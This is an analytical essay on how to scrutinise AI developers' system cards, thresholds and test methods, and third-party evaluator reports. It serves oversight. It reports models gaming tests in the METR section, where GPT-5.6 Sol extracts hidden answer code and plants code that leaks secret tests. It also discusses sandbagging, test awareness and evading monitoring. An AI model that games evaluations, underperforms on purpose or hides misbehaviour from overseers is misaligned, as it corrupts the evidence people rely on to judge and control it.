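Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Many people will read only its executive summary, which contains two judgements on chemical and biological weapons and one on AI research.

Anthropic concedes that Opus 5.5 has CB-1 capabilities, which concern the synthesis of known weapons, and applies the same expanded biological safeguards as for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An outsider therefore has little reason to dispute the threshold and can move on to checking whether the safeguards work.

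The other two judgements are that the model does not reach CB-2 and that AI is not yet speeding up Anthropic's own research enough to cross its threshold there. The summary contains these parts of the two claims:

| Part | CB-2 | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Novel chemical or biological weapons, with no attacker specified | Faster AI development, with no resulting harm specified |
| Level of concern | The model could substitute for scarce human expertise | The model could substitute for research staff, or AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of development |
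| Deciding result | None | A doubling, with no reference period or duration |
| Baseline | Claude Mythos 5.1, with no human baseline | Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's researchers in general terms |
| Score | None; the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 | None; "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1 |
| Reasoning | It shares several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 | It is far from replacing researchers, and internal measures show no sustained doubling |

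The card's chapter on Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, may fill some of these gaps. Only information that is also missing from that chapter counts as undisclosed.

In its reasoning on CB-2, Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several" of the weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 may have improved on the others, so a reader has to find out which weaknesses remain and whether they would be disqualifying on their own. The argument also depends on the judgement about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier with its own card.

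Anthropic often assesses a model by comparing it with another. In May it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model, and it judged Opus 5 against Mythos 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that models of similar ability should fall on the same side of a threshold. But he is concerned that the autonomy tests are saturated, which he thinks leaves Anthropic "going on vibes".

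Comparing a new model with an older one is a good argument if the older model was far below the threshold. If it was close, small improvements can add up and cross the threshold. If five successive models are each 5% better than the one before, the fifth is 28% better than the original model, although no single step looks alarming.

The AI research threshold at least contains a number, a doubling of the pace of work. The doubling must be sustained and AI must have caused it, so an outsider needs to know the original pace, how long the faster pace must last, and how Anthropic separates the effect of AI from that of more staff or computers. Separating these effects is the hardest part because it requires estimating how fast the work would have gone without AI.

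OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is more specific, with a reference year, a speed and a rough duration. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as an improvement the size of the step from o1 to o3, achieved in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. This threshold is also much higher than a doubling, so a more precise threshold isn't necessarily more cautious.

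Anthropic adds that external testing produced findings consistent with its judgement on AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that tests how well AI systems handle long tasks, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. METR examined whether AI had "dramatically accelerated" Anthropic's research, or would do so now, and wrote that it did not intend the work to verify compliance with any specific threshold. The work is therefore evidence about the model's research ability, but it does not confirm that Anthropic applied its own threshold correctly.

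### Thresholds that move

Version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the CB-2 threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*. The earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", while the new wording covers only models that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise".

A model that saves a trained weapons team several months of work but can't replace the team's best virologist would probably cross the old threshold and stay below the new one. Mowshowitz therefore considers the change a weakening. It could still be an improvement if a shortage of top experts is what stops people from making novel pathogens, but he doubts Anthropic's case for that. He also noticed that Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card.

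A reader who finds "below CB-2" in two cards has to check that both refer to the same threshold. The easiest place to start is a list of policy changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on changes since the previous report, with entries for both the AI research threshold and the novel weapons threshold. If a company doesn't publish such a list, the reader can compare the sentences that define each threshold in the old and new policies.

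A company can also change what it promises to do at a threshold. The clearest case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic had committed in version 2.2 to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but it removed its unilateral pause commitments in version 3.0. A reader who compared only the definitions of dangerous capabilities would miss this change. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly and at length, which Stelling and colleagues consider better practice than changing a policy without comment.

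They found less explanation elsewhere. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", with no number. That version also replaced two cyber thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks with a single shared definition. It added a provision that lets the company consider competitors' risk levels when deciding on a release, so a competitor's lower standards can justify lowering Google DeepMind's own.

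xAI's changes are easier to spot, because many of them consist of replacing "would" with "may". In February 2025 it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, and by August it wrote only that it "may" give them fuller versions of its publications.

Applying the old threshold to the new model also helps. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final policy, published in August, no longer contained them. The timing doesn't prove that Grok 4 was the reason, but it is a good reason to ask why xAI dropped the thresholds.

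### How developers' frameworks rate

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The scores for thresholds were especially low. Eight of the 12 companies got 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and most used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company got more than 10% for measurable safeguard thresholds, such as a maximum attack success rate. Unusually, xAI quantified the harm it wanted to avoid (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages from certain attacks), but like the others, it did not state what probability of that harm it would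 accept.

These percentages measure written commitments against an ideal that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, and they don't show whether a company keeps its promises. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, not the current one. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

Different criteria produce different rankings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do beyond their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Scores on individual criteria are more useful than the total score for checking a system card, because they show which part of a threshold a company has never defined.

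Vague thresholds can also make a framework harder to enforce. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had ignored "meaningful uplift" if the company had never defined the term.

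## Finding undisclosed limits in the tests

Even a precise threshold is useful only if the score compared with it shows what the model can do. A score shows what the model did with a particular set of tools, budget and marking scheme. A company can move the score across the threshold by changing any of these, without changing the model.

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the test conditions kept it from using the ability. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on capability unless the testers elicited the model's best performance. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI calls its evaluations a "lower bound" and says that further training, longer runs or a different harness might bring out more capability. This matters most for claims that a model is below a threshold, because those claims depend on low scores.

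A high score can be wrong too, because the model may have found a shortcut or seen the questions during training. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this error is fairly safe, since the company only spends money on safeguards it didn't need. In a comparison between models, or a test of how well a model behaves, it can hide a real problem.

For each test, a card should cover the eight items below. The last column shows how an outsider can notice that something is missing.

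| Item | What the card should state | Sign that it is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The software around the model, and whether the testers adapted it to this model | Outside testers get a much higher score with another harness |
| Tools | Whether the model could run code, search the web or use specialist software | The model fails at steps that customers complete with ordinary tools |
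| Token budget | The limit on text, turns, time or money for each attempt | The score still rises at the largest budget, or the card gives only one budget |
| Attempts | How many tries the model had at each task, and how many had to succeed | The card lists a "pass" without a number |
| Reasoning setting | The effort level behind each score | One score for a product that has several levels |
| Refusals | How many questions the model refused, and how the testers marked them | Scores on dangerous topics lag behind scores on harmless ones in the same field |
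| Scoring | The answer format, the grader and what earns credit | A flat result beside a general jump in capability, or an unexplained change of format |
| Human review | How many runs people read, and which successes they disqualified | A very high score with no mention of shortcuts |

None of these signs proves a fault. A flat result, for example, can simply mean that the model did not improve.

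### The o3 virology test

OpenAI's report on o3 included a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The questions ask the model to troubleshoot a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong. Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI used the easier format, in which the model picks a single answer. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1.

SecureBio later recommended the harder format, which requires every correct answer. When it tested both models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have become saturated and could no longer distinguish a better model from a worse one. The nine-point gap on the harder format is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about 2.4 standard errors if the test had about 350 questions, as in OpenAI's later cards.

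OpenAI disclosed in its report that it used single-select multiple choice, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But the report did not explain how the format might affect the result. OpenAI did explain this for another test, ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

An attentive reader could still have been suspicious, because OpenAI uses the step from o1 to o3 as its example of a large advance in AI research, and a model that much better overall would probably improve at least a little in virology.

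OpenAI has since adopted the harder format. In its July 2026 card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%, against a threshold of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. SecureBio's best result for the model on its virology test was 53.5%, close enough to make OpenAI's figure credible. The 55.5% is not comparable with o3's old 59%, which came from the easier format, so the lower score does not mean that OpenAI's models became worse at virology.

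In the same card, GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on two other biology tests. OpenAI says the tests may be saturated and the differences may be noise. Saturation is plausible for the multiple-choice test, where the best GPT-5.6 model scored 84.1%. It's less convincing for TroubleshootingBench, where Sol scored 48.0%, unless many of the questions have faulty answers. Noise is a better explanation there, since the standard error with 156 questions is about four points. SecureBio found that Sol beat GPT-5.5 by about nine points on another biology benchmark, World-Class Bio, so the model probably did improve.

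Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a similar pattern in a card from November 2026. OpenAI called the two models its most capable yet for cybersecurity, while their scores on the tests for High capability in biology fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but a test that no longer measures capability well could produce the same scores. In his post on Claude Opus 4.6, he suggests comparing results on dangerous topics with results on related harmless ones and asking for an explanation if they are inconsistent.

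Companies also replace whole tests. OpenAI explained in the July card that it had changed its capture-the-flag test, a set of hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text. The models had solved nearly all of the old puzzles, so OpenAI chose 63 new ones that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. The reason is sensible, but GPT-5.3-Codex is a poor baseline for the new set because its low score partly reflects how OpenAI picked the puzzles.

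### Token budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may use on each attempt. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a task scores zero, the same as a model that can't do the task.

In simulated attacks on networks run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and performance was still increasing at 100 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could finish the attack.

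In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect outside cybersecurity. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five tests, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. The models could keep submitting new answers, and in one condition the models were told whether each answer was right.

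| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
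| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

More tokens don't help on every test. HealthBench scores hardly changed even with more than 600 times the usual budget. Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because their usual budgets are already large. The FrontierMath result is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

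If a card shows scores at several budgets, a reader can judge whether the curve has flattened with the measure that McFadyen and colleagues use. With *y* as the score and *cap* as the largest budget, the growth still left at the end is

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth below 1 weak. Suppose a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million. Then *g* is 3 / 0.301, or about 10. If the trend continued, the model would score about 53% with 100 million tokens, so a company with a 50% threshold could not rely on the 43% score.

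The cut-off of 1 is strict, since two late successes are enough to push *g* above it in AISI's set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks with five runs each. By this measure, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on that set were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, and the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview levelled off at a high but not perfect score.

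Small budgets also distort comparisons between old and new models. AISI measures progress in cyber skills with an 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a small budget can make a new model look only slightly better than the old one when it is far better.

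Larger tests aren't especially expensive for a big developer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a 50-million-token run cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The total cost grows with the number of tasks and repeats, but a company that considers a capability potentially catastrophic can reasonably pay it.

### How testers count attempts and refusals

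A model that solves a task once in ten tries could be scored as 10% or as a success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. When *p* is 10%, that chance is 65% for ten attempts and 81% for sixteen.

Developers use different rules for scoring repeated attempts, sometimes in the same card. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag puzzle 16 times and reported a score based on 12 attempts. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, it reported the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over three runs, because it wanted to measure consistency on vulnerabilities its experts considered fairly easy. In its simulated networks, the model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A pass could therefore mean one success or 16, and a model that succeeds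 every time would be a much more reliable tool for an attacker.

The number of attempts allowed per task can largely determine the result. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved to do much better. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI allowed only one attempt at each AI research task.

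The right rule depends on the threat. An attacker who can see at once whether an exploit worked can run the model again, so a success rate of 10% at $10 a run means about $100 per successful attack. But a novice following laboratory instructions may not discover a mistake for weeks. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting models resubmit answers added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they weren't.

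Even when a model got no feedback on its answers, McFadyen and colleagues scored it on its best one. When they counted only its first or last answer, which is closer to how people use a model, scores fell on most of the tests.

Refusals can also make a score too low. OpenAI now reports two scores for one of its biology tests, one counting refusals as failures and the other counting refusals and evasive answers as successes. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% by the first method and 83.8% by the second, and the threshold is 80%. The model's real knowledge lies somewhere between, since it would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. A reader who saw only the first score would have placed the model well below the threshold.

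### Harnesses and tools

A long task soon exceeds the amount of text a model can consider at once. One solution is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performs better on its simulated cyberattacks with compaction than without it. A tester whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

Some errors have been far larger. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%, according to Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch. He adds that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities. Meta's conclusion was therefore correct, but its tests did not support it.

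Problems with tools can also limit how well people do in a study. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked expert teams to work with the model on demanding scientific tasks, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's disclosure that the teams had "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributes to specific product surfaces and tool use, not necessarily to the model. Anthropic also found pervasive errors of judgement by the model, which better software probably wouldn't fix. Readers can't tell how much the operational issues and the model's errors each contributed to the low scores, but without the disclosure they would have blamed the model alone.

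It helps to know where a run failed as well as how often. When the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, AISI warned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to get through first. A card that listed only the failure would have made the model look weak at a skill it never had a chance to use.

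### Shortcuts and METR's time horizons

Reward hacking, in which a model scores well by taking a shortcut, has become one of the main problems in measuring the strongest models. The clearest evidence comes from METR's time horizon estimates.

METR has paid software engineers and other specialists to do its tasks and recorded how long they took. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and checks by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

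This review can halve an estimate. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then at about 6 hours after removing the successes that came from reward hacking.

METR (2026) could not settle on an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests.

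| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks, which show where a strong model begins to fail.

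The 11.3 hours from METR's standard method could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly. The 270-hour figure includes credit for work the model didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it already regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It based its conclusion that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend.

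An outsider who sees a single time horizon in a card should therefore ask how many successes the reviewers disqualified, and what the number would have been under the other rules. If a card gives a very high score on coding tasks and doesn't mention shortcuts, the omission is reassuring only if the testers looked for shortcuts and found none. The testers' instructions also matter, because METR believes the wording of the task and harness prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

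Honest success on these tasks can also mislead readers about other kinds of work. METR's tasks have had clear, automatically checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out in November 2026, and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. So a long time horizon in software does not establish that a model can direct research, the ability that matters most for thresholds for automated AI research.

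### From the Claude 3.7 Sonnet dispute to current cards

Disagreements about elicitation used to be hard to resolve because companies published so little about it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and that its predecessor, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, scored 0.21. METR had previously got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks, which was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's result, while Anthropic's scores for the two models differed by only 0.03.

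AI Lab Watch took this as a sign that Anthropic had elicited its models poorly. Anthropic had written that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and a difference in budget or scoring might explain some of the gap. But Anthropic did not explain the difference, so readers could not tell which explanation was right. Anthropic's figures could not support a claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was weak at AI research when another tester had got twice the score from an older model.

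Developers now disclose more about their tests. The July card for GPT-5.6 plots many of its scores against reasoning effort and gives the number of questions in most tests, along with scores adjusted for refusals. In the card, OpenAI also says it suspects that some tests are saturated. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic described one test of whether the model could subvert oversight as "under-elicited" and said that this reduced its confidence in the result.

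Anthropic also published details of a check for refusals and sandbagging. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher then read those the model had flagged as suspicious. They found no explicit sandbagging, though Anthropic conceded that a subtle, unspoken kind could easily escape such a check. The disclosure is useful because it shows that the check was limited, since a person read only the transcripts that another Claude model had picked out.

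These disclosures improve on the 2025 reports on o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But each company chose what to disclose, and it can be very open about one test and vague about another in the same card.

### OpenAI's recommendations for evaluation reports

In May 2026, OpenAI published recommendations for third-party evaluators. They are also the most convenient standard for judging a developer's own card. OpenAI starts with the claim a test is meant to support, because each kind of claim requires a different set-up.

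To show what a model can do at its best, testers should use the strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. To show that one model is better than another, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use a shared harness or a fixed set of them. A score from a shared harness may be a fair comparison but a poor estimate of what either model can do at its best. To show that safeguards hold, testers should run the strongest attack the expected kind of attacker could mount.

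OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim, the task content, the exact system they tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The budget should include retries and, where possible, the expected cost of each success. The validity checks should cover reward hacking, refusals, sandbagging, contamination (test material that the model saw in training or could look up) and broken tasks that no model could solve fairly. If a score is still improving at the largest budget, the report should call it a lower bound.

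OpenAI has an interest in these rules, since evaluators who follow them are testing its products. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, its own software. It also warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is, and a developer could use that argument to dismiss an unwelcome result. The list is subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which leaves room to omit almost anything. OpenAI addresses the recommendations to outsiders and doesn't promise that its own cards will meet them.

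Most of the advice doesn't favour developers, though. Stronger elicitation tends to make a model look more dangerous. Two months earlier, AISI, a government body that doesn't sell models, had already called for evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, go further and ask for scores across a range of budgets.

A reader can apply the list to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. For the new capture-the-flag test, the card's text describes the tools and the harness but gives no token limit or number of attempts, so the reader has to look for them in the charts. Since Sol scored 96.7%, which OpenAI counts as above its High threshold, a larger budget could not change the conclusion. The budget matters much more for the claim that Sol is below Critical in cybersecurity. As evidence, OpenAI cites Sol's failure, in what it calls "high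 test-time-compute setups", to produce working exploits of critical severity against well-defended software. To treat this failure as more than a lower bound on Sol's ability, a reader needs to know how many tokens and attempts the model had, and whether it was still making progress when the testers stopped.

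## Reading statements by third-party evaluators

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also summarises tests by five outside organisations: SecureBio, METR, AISI, the security company Irregular, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming in AI models. OpenAI chose what to include in these summaries. A careful reader finds the evaluator's own report, usually on the evaluator's website, and compares it line by line with the developer's version. Seven things are worth comparing:

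- the scope of the tests, and which of the card's claims they bear on
- the version of the model
- the kind of access, such as reasoning traces or internal documents
- how much time the evaluator had
- whether the safeguards were on or off
- the evaluator's caveats, and which of them the developer left out
- who had the right to decide what the evaluator published

If the evaluator published nothing itself, the summary is only the developer's claim about the evaluator's work, and the reader lists it in the inventory as a process claim.

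### SecureBio on GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers four sets of difficult biology questions and three "agentic" evaluations, in which the model carries out long tasks such as designing proteins or programming a laboratory robot. SecureBio's biologists then questioned the model by hand. OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous biology queries and suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

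SecureBio had several checkpoints and reports results mainly for one "that was stated to be the representative launch candidate", so it relied on OpenAI's word that this checkpoint was representative. It also tested a "railfree" variant, another name for a helpful-only model.

OpenAI's and SecureBio's accounts mostly agree. Both report the nine-point gain over GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Both also report that the railfree variant found a known but inconvenient way to get past a commercial system that screens DNA orders. SecureBio adds that the launch candidate refused this task outright, which OpenAI's summary omits even though it favours OpenAI.

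On ReproBAIT, which asks a model to rebuild a published biological AI tool from its scientific paper, SecureBio reports 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI reports 85% for the railfree variant and 82% for GPT-5.5. All three figures can be right. Together they mean that the launch candidate did about as well as GPT-5.5, and only the railfree variant, which customers can't use, scored higher.

OpenAI's summary of the manual tests is, if anything, more worrying than SecureBio's. OpenAI writes that the model could give some people "substantial uplift", while SecureBio's post describes "meaningful expert uplift" and adds that the model still needed human judgement. But OpenAI's summary doesn't mention SecureBio's finding that, without the filters, the model occasionally included hazardous information in its answers, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations.

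The most important result came after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group on 26 June, when SecureBio tested the model's refusals with BioTIER, a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best models.

OpenAI's own figures look much better than SecureBio's. On OpenAI's "severe" biology prompts, Sol avoided unsafe answers 94.3% of the time, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 95.8%. The two tests use different prompts and count different things. For example, a vague but harmless answer would probably pass OpenAI's test and fail SecureBio's. OpenAI's test leaves out the product's filters, which should raise the refusal rate, so SecureBio's lower figure for the released model needs an explanation. SecureBio's figure also doesn't measure how dangerous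 the unrefused answers were.

SecureBio did not judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol crosses either of OpenAI's biological thresholds. The High threshold is about helping novices and the Critical threshold is about novel threats, while the question sets compare the model with PhD-level experts. SecureBio's virology score for the model is close to OpenAI's, but both evaluations used SecureBio's questions, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the test measures the right thing.

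### METR on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a railfree version, the model's raw reasoning traces and a guide to setting up Codex. It also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents inside the company. This is much more than a customer gets. METR doesn't state how long it had the model.

METR tested what the model can do but did little to test whether it behaves as intended. It says this is because, for current models, limited capability matters more than alignment in preventing a catastrophic loss of control.

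OpenAI labels its account of the results as its own summary and links to the full report. Side by side, they look like this:

| Point | METR | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | More than any other public model tested with the same harness | An unusually high rate |
| Possible cause | Prompts and the wording of tasks can affect the rate | Better instruction-following and training for persistence |
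| Time horizon | Three estimates, from 11.3 to over 270 hours, none robust | No estimates; not robust |
| Conclusion | Would not enable fully automated AI research, and is below Critical | Would not enable fully automated AI research |
| Grounds for it | OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend | Other evaluation results and incident reports from OpenAI |
| Later models | Fewer visible problems could be a reason for more concern | Not mentioned |

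OpenAI's explanation of the cheating appears in a paragraph about METR's findings, but it is OpenAI's opinion. The explanation could be right, but a reader who saw only the card might attribute it to METR.

OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 is below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, while METR concluded only that it is below Critical, a higher threshold. METR's report is therefore not evidence for OpenAI's claim. OpenAI doesn't say it is, but someone who reads the two statements close together could assume that METR had confirmed the rating.

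METR says it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. The two had an informal understanding that the review would look only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It put a similar notice on its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

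OpenAI's right to block publication makes a favourable report weaker evidence than it looks, even if OpenAI never used that right, because readers can't see the reports that a developer might have blocked. Readers can give more weight to the parts that depend only on public information, which METR is free to publish.

METR's tone was fairly reassuring. It argued that OpenAI had caught and reported the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, so OpenAI would probably catch worse behaviour too. This argument holds only if worse behaviour would be as easy to see. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* contrasts METR's argument with a result from Apollo Research. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in 16% of samples that it was in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo acknowledges that the model might be less aware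 of tests or might just reveal its awareness less often. The second possibility would weaken METR's argument. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in the model, and it concedes that outsiders can't establish before release whether a model has learned to evade monitoring.

### What different evaluators can know

**Government institutes** can build tests that few others can. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. A Fisher exact test gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not certain. AISI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack small, poorly defended company networks once inside them, but warned that real networks are larger and more complex. AISI had the full reasoning traces for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the older models, which makes some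 of its comparisons unreliable.

An institute that needs a company's goodwill for early access has a reason to stay on friendly terms with it, and the institute's government may also want to attract AI companies. These incentives don't show that AISI softened its findings, but readers can check whether it published its own account or left the reporting to the developer.

Non-profits such as METR and SecureBio often know one risk better than anyone else outside the companies, and they can also review a company's reasoning. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic's conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Readers can judge the claim's strength better from that than from another benchmark score. These non-profits depend on companies for access, as government institutes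 do, but they lack government backing.

A reader first needs to know who paid for an assessment, because a commercial tester may be selling its services to the company it assesses. The reader can then check whether the tester's own report matches the developer's system card. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and OpenAI's summary agree that GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol found. But Irregular gives the success rate for whichever harness did best, while OpenAI labels its chart as results from Irregular's own harness. These may be the same runs, but a reader has to check before comparing the percentages.

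Teams that test the public product have only black-box access to closed models, but they can publish without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR worked with the developers on 12, and the three it did without any company's involvement all covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

Even good evaluators can seem to contradict each other. METR ranked GPT-5.6 Sol highest for cheating, but in AISI's cyber tests it tried to cheat in 12% of samples, less often than GPT-5.5 (15%). The tasks and prompts were different, so both can be right. Neither result supports the claim that GPT-5.6 generally cheats more or less than GPT-5.5.

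### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Rival developers can evaluate each other's models. They know how to get the best performance out of a model and have large collections of private tests, but they also have an obvious interest in the result. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and each relaxed some of the safeguards on its own models for the tests. They published the results in August in separate posts, both titled *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*.

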